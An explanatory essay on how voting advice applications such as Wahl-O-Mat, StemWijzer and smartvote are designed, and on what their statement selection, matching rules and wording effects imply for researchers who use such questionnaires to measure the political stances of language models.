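# What voting advice application design teaches about measuring the values of AI systems

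## How a voting advice application works, and why AI systems are given its questions

A voting advice application (VAA) is a questionnaire, nowadays a website or an app, that compares a voter's opinions with those of the parties or candidates in an election. The voter responds to a few dozen policy statements that the parties have already answered, and a formula ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the voter's. Well-known examples are Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, the Dutch StemWijzer and the Swiss smartvote. Since early 2023, researchers have also put these questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which political stances the models express. Used this way, the questionnaire is a value elicitation instrument, a fixed set of questions and scoring rules meant to show what values or stances an AI system expresses. Political scientists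 have studied for almost two decades how much a VAA's result depends on its design, and anyone who gives the questionnaire to an AI system also adopts its makers' design choices.

### From a school booklet to the internet

The first StemWijzer came out in 1989 as a teaching aid. Its makers, Schuszler, de Graaf and Lucardie, describe it in *Zin en onzin over de Stemwijzer 2002* as a package for secondary schools, with a booklet of 60 statements and a diskette. It was modelled on the personality tests in weekly magazines, according to Fossen, Anderson and Tiemeijer in *Voorgeprogrammeerd* (2012). The scoring assumed that all Dutch parties fit on a single line. Each statement was worth between 0 points (the Socialist Party's end) and 50 (the end of the orthodox Protestant SGP), and pupils averaged the points for the statements they agreed with. Schools took the booklet in large numbers, but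 only about 50 diskettes were distributed.

A more sophisticated digital version followed in 1994, and StemWijzer went online in 1998, when 6,500 voters used it. It gave more than two million recommendations at each of the 2002 and 2003 elections. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) launched the Wahl-O-Mat in 2002 with 27 statements and only the parties that sat in parliament or polled above three per cent. Since 2009 it has had 38 statements and has been open to every party on the ballot, as bpb's *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat* records. Smartvote started in Switzerland in 2003 and matches voters with individual candidates, because Swiss voters can choose among the names on a list. Kieskompas, a Dutch competitor of StemWijzer, launched in 2006 and places the user among the parties on a two-dimensional map.

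Voting advice applications (VAAs) are now widely used. In a March 2026 editorial, *Voting Advice Applications*, Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) put StemWijzer's use at over 9 million in 2023 and the Wahl-O-Mat's at around 26 million for the 2025 German federal election. They also cite a September 2025 census that found at least one VAA in more than 80 countries, up from 43 in 2016. ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports more than 8 million completed StemWijzers for the early Dutch election of October 2025. These counts can overstate the number of users, because one voter can fill in the questionnaire several times. *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, by Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, therefore uses post-election surveys from 48 elections in 15 democracies, and it also finds that use has risen steadily in most countries.

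### The working parts

A statement is usually one policy proposal in one sentence, such as "Air traffic should be taxed higher" from the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat. StemWijzer has about 30 statements. Smartvote had 75, phrased as questions, for the 2023 national election.

Answer scales differ between applications. A Wahl-O-Mat user can agree, disagree, choose "neutral" or skip the statement, and the calculation excludes skipped statements. Smartvote's standard questions have four options and no middle one. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) codes them as 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. Smartvote also uses a seven-point scale for questions about general values and a five-point scale for questions about public spending. The European VAA euandi has a scale that starts at "completely agree" and includes a "neutral" option, according to its *Calculating the nearest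 political party*.

A VAA also needs reference positions, which are the answers of the parties or other actors it compares the user with. The makers of StemWijzer get them by asking the parties, which avoids arguments over what a manifesto means. The Wahl-O-Mat's party answers, and the short justifications printed with them, also come exclusively from the parties, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht halbe Million Nutzungen* (2026). In Switzerland, candidates fill in the smartvote questionnaire themselves. Over 4,900 did so in 2023, 85 per cent of those standing, according to smartvote's *Frequently asked questions*. Candidates must answer every question to appear in the results, while voters may skip some. To match a voter with a whole list, smartvote averages the answers of the candidates on it.

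The matching rule is the formula that turns two sets of answers into a score of closeness. StemWijzer's rule, as Schuszler and colleagues describe it, measures distance. A statement adds no points if user and party give the same answer, one if just one of them is neutral, and two if one agrees and the other disagrees. With thirty statements, a party can be anywhere from 0 to 60 points away, and the party with the fewest points ranks first. The Wahl-O-Mat counts agreement instead. bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014) describes a rule that gives two points for the same answer, one for a neighbouring answer and none for opposite answers, then divides the total by the highest possible. In its worked example, a party with 50 of a possible 78 points appears as a 64.1 per cent match.

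Smartvote places each answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and adds up the differences between the voter's answers and the candidate's. Take a voter who answers yes to four questions and a candidate who answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes. The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which makes 200 out of a possible 400. The match is therefore 50 per cent, although the two gave the same answer to only one of the four questions. Smartvote warns its users that a 70 per cent match does not mean identical answers on 70 per cent of the questions. Until 2025 it used a different formula, the straight-line distance between two points, and smartvote's *Voting recommendation* points out that the percentage depends on the formula.

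Users can also give a statement an issue weight, which makes it count for more or less than the others. In StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat, a statement the user marks counts double. Smartvote lets voters choose a weight of 2, 1 or 0.5 but doesn't offer weights to candidates, so a candidate can't indicate that one of the 75 questions matters more than the rest.

In the last step, all three tools show a ranking. Smartvote also shows a "smartspider", a web-shaped chart with eight thematic axes, and a two-dimensional map. The weights change the ranking but not the chart or the map. Because the smartspider uses only some of the questions, a voter's top-ranked candidate can have a smartspider that looks quite different from the voter's own.

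In a made-up example, one user and three parties answer five statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and every statement counts equally.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 | Answers identical to the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Party A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Party B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Party C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

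The simplest matching rule counts only identical answers. By this rule, party A ranks first, with four matches out of five. But A is also the only party with an answer at the opposite end of the scale from the user's. Party C ranks last, though it leans the same way as the user on all five statements.

### What a language model does with a question

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text the model is given before it begins to answer. If a researcher puts several statements into one conversation, the earlier statements and answers are part of the prompt for the next one.

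The question usually follows a system prompt, a standing instruction about the role the model should take or the form of its answers. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested several models with the Wahl-O-Mat, using the system prompt "You are a honest bot who evaluates political statements with your opinion" and following each statement with "Do you agree?". *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave smartvote to 66 models and instructed them to reply with only one of the four options. Voters get neither instruction. The first invites the model to have an opinion, and the second restricts how the model may express one.

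The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "agree" has a probability of 60 per cent and "disagree" 40, a researcher who asks only once has a 40 per cent chance of recording "disagree". A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Barmettler set it to zero, so the software always took the most probable token. This makes the results much easier to repeat, but it hides whether the model gave its answer a probability of 51 per cent or 99. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, kept the random draw and collected 30 answers to every prompt to test whether the more frequent answer was frequent enough to be meaningful.

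Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a model that continues text of any kind and any political leaning. Companies then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte describe this further training for the original ChatGPT in an appendix to *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023). Human trainers first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI then built a second model to rank candidate answers by quality, and used its scores to adjust ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The 24 chatbots that Rozado tested in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) included some that had only the imitation step and some that also had reinforcement learning.

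A chatbot's "agree" may therefore come from the web pages it learned from, the preferences of the people who trained it, or the company's content filters. Hartmann and colleagues list all three as possible sources of a political leaning and leave open how much each contributes.

### Why researchers took up the questionnaires

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the paper by Hartmann and colleagues followed in January. They report using 630 political statements, including repetitions. They took 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 German election, 30 from StemWijzer for the Dutch election of the same year and 62 from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. As checks, they ran the German and compass sets five more times each. On the Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT matched the Greens best, at 72.4 per cent, and the party that the paper labels Nationalists worst, at 38.2 per cent.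 On StemWijzer, it matched the Dutch green party GroenLinks best, at 47 per cent.

One of the five checks repeated the first German run word for word. This time the match with the Greens was 65.8 per cent and the match with the Nationalists was 44.7 per cent. Random drawing alone can produce a shift of this size. The Greens lost 5 out of 76 Wahl-O-Mat points but still came first.

That version of ChatGPT is no longer in use, but other researchers have adopted the procedure. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it using the Wahl-O-Mat for the European election, and Ceron and colleagues assembled ProbVAA, a collection drawn from the VAAs of seven countries.

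The obvious alternative to questions from a voting advice application was the Political Compass Test. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 articles up to February 2024 that used it to test language models. Its 62 propositions tend to be general ("the freer the market, the freer the people"), and respondents choose from four options, none of them neutral. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test is convenient because it isn't tied to a particular country.

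Ceron and colleagues preferred VAAs because their statements concern practical policies over a wide range of issues, and because real parties have answered the same statements. A VAA result such as "closest to the Greens" depends on the Greens' own answers, whereas the designers of the compass decide which answers count as left and how far each one moves the respondent. This advantage is limited, because somebody still chose the VAA's statements and matching rule, and a researcher who then calls the Greens a left-wing party is again relying on an outside classification. The main complaint of Röttger and colleagues also applies to VAAs, which they name alongside the compass as multiple-choice formats that people hardly ever use when they talk to a chatbot.

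### The same questions for a different purpose

Voters answer the statements to help them compare parties. The makers of StemWijzer have always called its aim educational, and bpb says that the Wahl-O-Mat is not a voting recommendation. Users see the result, know roughly what it should be, and can go back and change an answer or a weight. Schuszler and colleagues concede that thirty statements may match a left-wing voter with the ChristenUnie, a Christian party, but they reply that a voter who wants nothing to do with Christian politics will simply look at the next party on the list.

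When a language model answers the questions, researchers publish its answers as facts about the model. A badly worded statement that would only briefly irritate a voter therefore becomes evidence about an AI system's values. A voter who gets a poor match can recognize it and look at the next party on the list, but when a model is tested, there is no user who knows the right answer well enough to reject a wrong one.

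Using a model to advise voters is a separate matter. Wahl.Chat, which *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) examines together with the Wahl-O-Mat, went online a few weeks before the German election of 2025 and answers questions about the parties' programmes. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) is about ChatEP2024, a chatbot built to work as a VAA for the European election. In these cases the voter holds the opinions, and the worry is that the chatbot may misreport a party or steer the user. How well a model does this job, such as whether it summarises manifestos correctly, does not necessarily show whether it has a political leaning of its own.

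### Reliability and validity

Reliability means that the same respondent gives the same answer when somebody repeats the question or changes it in a harmless way. Schuszler and colleagues report that since 1998 they have launched StemWijzer at events where members of parliament and candidates try it out, and that only once did it match a member with the wrong party, the liberal VVD instead of the Christian democratic CDA. When she tried again, she got the CDA. The makers offer this as reassurance, but the same person had got two different results, and on the second run she knew which party was supposed to appear.

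Validity is whether the answers show what the researcher takes them to show. A model that agrees with every statement is perfectly reliable, but its answers don't show what it favours. One kind of evidence for validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing, known as convergent validity. Hartmann and colleagues had some evidence of this, since the Wahl-O-Mat, StemWijzer and the political compass test all placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left. But all three ask for agreement or disagreement with one-sentence statements, so a quirk in how the model handles such statements would affect all three results.

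Criterion validity is whether a measure agrees with something closer to the truth, such as actual conduct. StemWijzer's result for the member of parliament could be checked against the party she belonged to. A language model has no party membership, so the nearest thing to a criterion is what it does when given real political work, such as drafting a speech or assessing a bill.

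## Choosing the statements

A VAA could contain any number of policy statements, but voters will only answer a few dozen. For the 2019 Swiss election, the smartvote team gathered more than 1,500 proposals from party and government websites, the media and the public. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team reduces such a list to at most 75 questions, which researchers and selected users then check. Including any of the discarded proposals might have changed a voter's result.

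### What the builders look for

Builders in different countries use much the same criteria to choose statements. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) summarises them. Each statement should be politically relevant, and the set should cover many issues. Some parties should agree with each statement and others should not. In some cases the parties can veto a statement or negotiate its wording.

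StemWijzer's makers look for issues that matter in the campaign and will dominate the next parliamentary term. The Wahl-O-Mat's makers also want topics that interest young people. The team behind the Belgian application Doe De Stemtest gives important issues more statements and drops any statement on which all parties agree. None of these guidelines concerns the resulting advice, and according to Walgrave and colleagues, builders don't systematically check how often each party would rank first.

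In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave classified 954 statements to find out how well builders meet their own criteria. The statements came from 26 applications that appeared in nine countries between 2002 and 2012, and they covered a wide range of issues. No builder scored above 0.06 on an index that runs from 0 (every issue gets the same share) to 1 (all statements concern a single issue). Taxes and government finances were the most common subject, at 11 per cent of statements, and housing was the least common, at 1 per cent.

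Relevance was harder to establish. Van Camp and colleagues compared the statements with party manifestos from the same elections, assuming that parties write most about what matters most. They found no significant correlation across 13 issue categories (r = –0.18). The economy took up 23 per cent of the manifestos but only 4 per cent of the statements, while government finances took up 5 per cent of the manifestos and 14 per cent of the statements. The economy accounts for much of this mismatch, since the published percentages for the other twelve categories give a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. The boundary between "economy" and "government finances" may also matter, since it is easy to turn a policy into a question about spending. Still, Van Camp and colleagues identify a real conflict between two of the criteria, because a builder who covers many issues has to include minor ones,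 which leaves less room for the major ones.

Builders did better at choosing statements that distinguish parties. On 93 per cent of the statements, at least one party disagreed with the others. The figure was 100 per cent for StemWijzer but only 78 per cent for the Finnish application YLE. But a fifth of the statements that distinguished parties only separated one party from all the rest, and in about a quarter of those cases that party had 5 per cent of the electorate or less.

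### Half a million Belgian questionnaires

Different questionnaires gave Dutch voters different advice. In 2006, StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28 per cent of a group of voters, while Kieskompas recommended it to 12 per cent of the same group. Only 43 per cent of the people who used both got the same advice. Walgrave and colleagues take these figures from a 2007 paper by Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel. They also cite a comparison of StemWijzer's recommendations across years, in which the Christian democratic CDA received 11 per cent in 2002, 3 per cent in 2003 and 15 per cent in 2006.

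Walgrave and colleagues suspected that the choice of statements explained the differences in results, but neither comparison could prove it. StemWijzer and Kieskompas also differ in how they establish the parties' positions and calculate a match, and the parties and voters may have changed between elections. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which they varied only the choice of statements.

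The data came from the preparations for Doe De Stemtest in 2007. Political scientists from four Belgian universities wrote 50 statements, balanced them by issue and direction, and tested them on students. The parties accepted the statements and answered them. In a telephone survey, a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians then responded to all 50, choosing to agree, disagree or say they were neutral. The application had room for 36 statements.

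There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, and the researchers drew 500,000 of them at random. For each set, they calculated which party was closest to each of the 1,000 respondents, counting every statement equally, and recorded the percentage of respondents for whom each party came first. The respondents and parties stayed the same, so only the choice of statements could change the results. The table shows these percentages for the five main parties and alliances.

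| Party or alliance | Actual vote in 2007 | Average share of advice | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats (CD&V–N-VA) | 29.6 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Far right (Vlaams Belang) | 19.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 18.8 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 16.3 | 39.2 | 7.2 |
| Greens (Groen!) | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The Christian democrats' share of the advice ranged from 5 to 32 per cent depending on the set of statements, the liberals' from 0.3 to 23 per cent, and Vlaams Belang's from 4 to 26 per cent.

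The standard deviations, between 2.5 and 7.2 points, look small beside these ranges. A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. When results follow a bell curve, as most of these did, about two thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average, so about two thirds of the sets gave the Christian democrats between 12 and 20 per cent of the advice. That is a fairly narrow peak statistically, but getting 20 per cent instead of 12 means two thirds more recommendations for the party. Some 840,000 people had used the 2004 edition of Doe De Stemtest, and with that many users a shift of 4.1 points is about 34,000 people.

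The extremes are much rarer and unlikely to come about by accident. A share of 32 per cent is almost four standard deviations above the Christian democrats' average. If the shares follow a bell curve, about one random set of statements in 20,000 would produce a share that high. The set that Doe De Stemtest used gave results close to the average for every party.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because a random draw can leave out most of the statements on immigration or welfare, which a careful builder would not do. It may also understate the problem, because any two sets of 36 drawn from the same 50 statements share at least 22, and 26 on average, while two teams working independently would share far fewer. For a simple average over statements, drawing 36 from 50 gives about half the standard deviation of drawing 36 from an endless supply of similar statements (the factor is the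 square root of 14/50, or 0.53). This is only a rough guide, because a party's share of advice isn't a simple average.

The table also shows a slant towards the socialists that redrawing the sets could not remove. They averaged 39.2 per cent of the advice but won 16.3 per cent of the vote. People vote for reasons other than policy, so the two numbers need not agree. However, Walgrave and colleagues accept that another batch of 50 statements might have favoured another party. Their 500,000 sets show how much the advice varies around the average for this batch, but not whether the batch itself was fair. In a second run with weighted statements, the results varied more on average.

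### Which statements help which party

Someone who wants a particular party to do well can choose questions that favour it. Berdoz and colleagues used smartvote data from the 2023 Swiss election to find the questions that would help each party most, measured by how often its candidates appeared at the top of voters' lists. In the canton of St. Gallen, the 12 best questions for the Greens raised their share of these places by 120 per cent compared with the full questionnaire. The party that gained most from such a selection increased its share by 261 per cent. Berdoz and colleagues nevertheless consider such manipulation unlikely, because it requires knowing how voters and candidates will answer.

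Statements chosen in good faith also affect the results in predictable ways. In *A perfect match?*, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014) asked how often Doe De Stemtest matches voters with the parties they should prefer under the left-right proximity model. In this old theory of voting, parties and voters occupy places on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers the nearest party. The application's output resembled this model. When they included more statements about left-right issues, the application matched more left-wing voters with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing parties. Parties at the extremes also gained. Including more statements about salient issues put parties at a disadvantage.

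A builder therefore can't assume that adding statements on an important subject is neutral. But the benchmark defines a good match by left-right position, so a questionnaire with more left-right statements will agree with it better. Better agreement could mean worse advice for a voter who cares mainly about animal welfare or local self-government.

Some results depend less on the choice of statements. König and Nyhuis (2020), in *Assessing the applicability of vote advice applications for estimating party positions*, used the 2017 Wahl-O-Mat to estimate where the German parties stand, then reweighted the statements using three outside sources to correct for the makers' selection. The estimated positions changed very little. This is consistent with the Belgian simulation, because a party's position summarises many answers and may barely move when a few are given less weight, but even a small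 movement can change which of two parties is nearer to a voter. Reweighting also can't reveal what omitted statements would have shown.

### When voters leave questions unanswered

Voters also select among the statements when they stop early or skip questions. About 76 per cent of smartvote users don't complete the questionnaire, and 34 per cent answer fewer than 30 of the 75 questions. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate‐Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell such users how much their list of candidates might still change.

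The accuracy of an early list is its overlap with the list the user would get after answering all 75 questions. In the canton of Zurich each list has 36 candidates, so an early list that shares 18 with the final one is 50 per cent accurate. The application can't calculate this figure while the user is still answering, but it can estimate it. A statistical model uses the answers so far to estimate the user's position on a two-dimensional political map. It then draws many plausible positions and fills in the missing answers for each. Every completed questionnaire gives a list of 36 candidates, and the average overlap between these lists and the current one is the estimated certainty.

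Bachmann and colleagues tested this on 1,122 smartvote users whom they had selected to represent the canton's population. The best version was off by 6.3 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 for a progress bar that rises by the same amount with each question. The advice also settled slowly in the simulation. After 15 questions, half of the candidates who appeared on both a user's current list and the list the model predicted went on to make the final list. After 35 questions, three quarters did.

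In an experiment with 130 people from the canton, users who saw an artificially high certainty figure answered 49 questions on average, while those who saw the accurate estimate answered 63. Most said the display had not influenced their decision to stop. An accurate figure could therefore improve people's advice by leading them to answer more questions. Another approach is to ask the most useful questions first. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes adaptive questionnaires, in which each question depends on the voter's previous answers.

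Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that all of this assumes the list after 75 questions is correct. A user who answers all 75 gets a certainty of 100 per cent, even though 75 other questions might have produced a different list.

### Redrawing the items of an AI benchmark

The Belgian method is easy to apply to language models because, once several models have answered a set of statements, a researcher can redraw the set without querying the models again. In a procedure called the bootstrap, she draws statements at random from the full set, allowing repeats, until she has as many as before, then recalculates every model's score and rank. After repeating this several thousand times, she can report a range of ranks for each model and, for each pair of models, how often one ranks above the other. Allowing repeats approximates taking a fresh sample from a large supply of similar statements,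 so the overlap that may have narrowed the Belgian results is less of a problem.

Some recent studies of AI systems vary the questionnaire in other ways. *Political Plasticity* (2026) expands a set of 20 political questions to 200. If the new questions are independent of the old ones, having ten times as many should reduce the error from random selection to about a third of its original size. If they are variations on the old ones, the gain is smaller. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and checks whether differences between languages persist under alternative versions of the questionnaire, but it does not test what 62 other statements would have shown.

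A third approach is to pool existing questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) combines all 62 compass statements with 25 questions from a quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 1,556 from Pew's surveys of the US public. A pool this large reduces the role of chance, but the questions still reflect what their authors thought mattered. Nearly all of them cover topics that American pollsters considered relevant between 2017 and 2021.

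The same study classified the compass statements by political direction and found 36 that lean right, 20 that lean left and 6 that aren't political. Redrawing statements at random doesn't correct this imbalance, because a random selection will on average also contain almost twice as many right-leaning statements as left-leaning ones. Researchers can correct it by drawing the same number from each group, but only if they have thought to look for the imbalance, and they have to decide which statements count as left or right.

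Deliberate selection of statements is a bigger danger with AI systems than with voters. The manipulation that Berdoz and colleagues consider unlikely requires knowing the answers in advance, and anyone who tests a model can easily get them. A company could put a thousand statements to its model and publish the forty that make it look moderate, while a critic could publish the forty that make it look extreme. Redrawing from the published forty would not reveal this selection. The remedy is to fix the list of statements before the model answers any, or to publish every statement asked.

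### Taking the questions from real use

However a researcher redraws the statements, somebody has to decide which ones belong in the pool. In an election, that choice depends largely on the issues in the campaign. "Air traffic should be taxed higher" was relevant in 2021 because the parties on the ballot might go on to raise that tax. A language model is not running for office, so there is no campaign to show which issues are relevant to it. When researchers give a model the Wahl-O-Mat, they use statements that were chosen for their relevance in a particular country in a particular year.

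One alternative is to ask about the subjects that people bring to chatbots. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a test of political bias, this way. They took the first messages of 1.77 million real conversations between users and language models, drawn from five collections. They kept only English messages and removed those about programming and other irrelevant subjects, which left about 408,000. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick out the messages about political issues, and it found about 32,100. It was right on 94.7 per cent of 1,000 messages labelled by hand.

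Next, a program grouped similar messages into 396 clusters of at least 15 messages each. The researchers discarded clusters of spam, very toxic material, requests to forecast events, and messages that had only their format in common. They extracted 212 issues from the remaining clusters and wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each. The issues ranged from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

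The wording of the requests comes from users too. About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each request with a blank and removed any words that favoured one side, but otherwise left the text as it was, including the spelling mistakes. One template reads "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. This produced 3,916 templates, and combining them with three versions of each of the 212 issues gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 templates in their experiments, or 636,000 prompts per model.

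This procedure replaces the builder's judgement of relevance with evidence, although some judgement remains. The users in the five collections are not a random sample of chatbot users. Some accepted free access to a model in return for their data, and others shared their conversations through a browser plug-in. More than a third of the political messages didn't fit into any cluster, so they contributed no issues. The clusters contained between 15 and 540 messages, but each of the 212 issues gets the same number of prompts, so a subject that users raise often counts no more than one they rarely mention. Röttger and colleagues say they didn't aim to represent any particular country's politics, and that others can add issues to do so.

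Prompts can cover real subjects without using real wording. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extended IssueBench to tasks other than writing assistance and compared its templates with prompts a language model wrote from scratch. The model-written prompts were rated as realistic as real ones and gave more accurate estimates of a model's stance than the templates did. One possible reason is that a template has to fit every issue. A request for a poem makes sense for "capitalism" but seems odd for the regulation of cryptocurrency.

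### Statements that separate parties but not models

VAA builders keep the statements on which parties disagree, but models may not disagree on the same ones. Barmettler gave smartvote to 66 models, which ended up close together, and the published version of *IssueBench* (2026) also found very similar biases in ten models. When respondents are this similar, a few statements can decide their order.

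Suppose two models answer the 38 statements of a Wahl-O-Mat and differ on only three. Model A is closer to the Greens on two of these, and model B is closer by the same amount on the third. A researcher would report that A is closer to the Greens overall. If she repeatedly samples 38 statements at random from the original 38, allowing repeats, A comes out closer in about 61 per cent of the samples, B in about 18 per cent, and the two tie in the rest. The reported order is therefore weak evidence about how the models would compare on other statements. A finding that both models are close to the Greens could still be solid, because it depends on all 38 answers.

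A researcher who mainly wants to compare models could select statements on which they differ. This would make the ranking clearer, but it would also make the models look further apart than they are. VAAs have the same effect on parties. This does not harm voters, who have to choose between the parties and gain little from learning what they all agree on.

The statements that VAA builders discard may be the most important ones for evaluating a model. If every party supports women's right to vote, a statement about it can't help a voter choose, so builders leave it out. A model that opposed women's suffrage could then still match well with a mainstream party. IssueBench doesn't require its issues to be divisive, and 25 of its 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. If every model writes negatively about white supremacy, that issue can't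 be used to rank them, but it would still reveal a model that wrote in favour of it.

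## Wording, and the tendency to agree

After choosing an issue, the makers of a VAA have to put it into a sentence. They can propose that the city allow cars into the centre or that it ban them, and a voter who agrees with one version should disagree with the other. They can easily test this online by showing different visitors different versions. The best evidence comes from the March 2014 local election in the Dutch city of Utrecht, when Kieskompas randomly assigned 41,505 visitors to one of five versions of its questionnaire.

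### The header above a statement

Many VAAs print a theme such as "Economy" above each statement. In *Voting wiser*, van de Pol (2016) tested whether this label affects the answers by comparing left-wing and right-wing headers above the same 17 statements. For example, some visitors saw a proposal to raise parking charges under "Nature & Environment", and others saw it under "Mobility". The analysis covered 31,112 users, who answered on a five-point scale.

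On average, a right-wing header moved answers 0.01 points to the right. The largest shift was 0.085 points, on a statement about extra money to fight children's language deficiencies, which got more support under "Culture & Education" than under "Finances". That is equivalent to one user in twelve moving one step, say from "neutral" to "agree". Five of the 17 statements showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about one expected by chance. For one of the five, the effect was the opposite of what was expected, as more people accepted the demolition of social housing under "Social policy" than under "Safety".

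Van de Pol argues that because a header is a small change, the wording of the statements must have larger effects. This is plausible, but the header experiment did not test it.

Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues (2019), in *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, reanalysed the Utrecht data and included the version without headers. Compared with that version, either kind of header moved users to the left if they scored low on political sophistication, a combination of education and political interest. For the least sophisticated group the shift was about 0.15 points, far more than the difference between the two kinds of header. One suggested explanation is that "Finance" made people think of government support for weaker groups, when the researchers had meant it to suggest costs. This comparison is less clean than the first, because the version without headers also had a different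 mix of positive and negative statements, which the researchers corrected for statistically. Still, anyone who copies a VAA into a prompt should report whether they included the headers.

### "Allow" and "ban"

Survey researchers have long known that "forbid" and "not allow" get different answers. In an experiment Rugg published in 1941, 75 per cent of respondents would not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54 per cent would forbid them. In *Positive vs. Negative*, Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016) used the Utrecht questionnaire to test whether VAA users react the same way. They wrote a positive and a negative version of 16 statements. Six of the negative versions used a word such as "ban", and ten used an explicit negation such as "not".

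People were slightly more favourable to a policy when the statement opposed it. When the statement used a word like "ban", average support for the policy rose from 3.03 to 3.08 on the five-point scale, as if one user in 20 had moved one step. When it used "not", average support rose from 2.98 to 3.00. This is probably because a negative proposal sounds harsher, so people hesitate to endorse it.

The average effect of wording can be small because large effects on individual statements cancel out. Holleman and colleagues report that for 80 per cent of statements with words like "ban", the effect lies between –0.59 and +0.69 points. But this range matches the spread of average answers between statements, and the published model has no term that lets the wording effect vary by statement, so the range doesn't show how much the effect varies. There is better evidence that the effect differs between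 groups of users. Measured in standard deviations between statements, the effect of words like "ban" was 0.39 for the least sophisticated users and 0.06 for the most sophisticated.

The experiment did not test whether the voting advice changed. If a new wording shifts voters' and parties' answers by the same amount, the match between them may stay the same. That is less likely with a language model, because a researcher who rewords a statement for the model normally still compares its answer with the parties' answers to the original wording.

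### Statements that users do not understand

Users sometimes don't know what a statement means. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people thought aloud while using a VAA and had difficulty with about one statement in five. If a statement proposed changing the VAT rate, for example, they might not know what VAT is, how high the rate is now, or why anyone would want to change it. They rarely looked this up, and instead made an assumption and answered based on that.

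The three experiments in the 2026 article used copies of StemWijzer to test whether help inside the tool makes a difference. In the first, 93 people, almost all university students, worked either without explanations or with a chatbot. The chatbot had buttons for the meaning of a term, the current situation, and the arguments for and against. Users could also type questions, but the researchers had written all the answers in advance. Participants with the chatbot consulted it on 45 per cent of the statements. They chose the neutral option or skipped the statement 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent in the group without help.

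The second experiment took place in hairdressers, tattoo shops and municipal buildings, with 144 participants. It found a difference in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The third, with 159 people before the 2024 European election, compared the chatbot with ordinary clickable explanations. Users rated the two equally well and took sides equally often. The benefit therefore seems to come from the information, however users get it. The chatbot wasn't good at conversation, and in the third experiment it answered only 27.5 per cent of typed questions correctly.

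Privacy rules allowed the researchers to record whether a user took a side, but not which one. The results suggest that explanations make people more willing to take a side, but do not show that it is the side they would take if they were well informed. In the first two experiments, users of the chatbot felt they knew more but did no better on a test of facts.

A language model can usually explain what VAT is. But judging a proposal to raise it also requires knowing the current rate, and the model may rely on an old figure or one from another country. If it replies only "agree", the researcher can't see the mistake. She could first ask the model to describe the current situation, but that description becomes part of the prompt and may change the answer.

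### How agreeing becomes a political position

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It does little harm to a left-right score if agreement is the left-wing answer to half of the statements and the right-wing answer to the other half. But if agreement is the left-wing answer to 20 statements out of 30, a respondent who agrees with everything gives 20 left-wing answers and 10 right-wing ones, and appears moderately left-wing without having considered the policies. If the makers reworded five of those 20 statements so that agreement became the right-wing answer, the same respondent would score in the centre.

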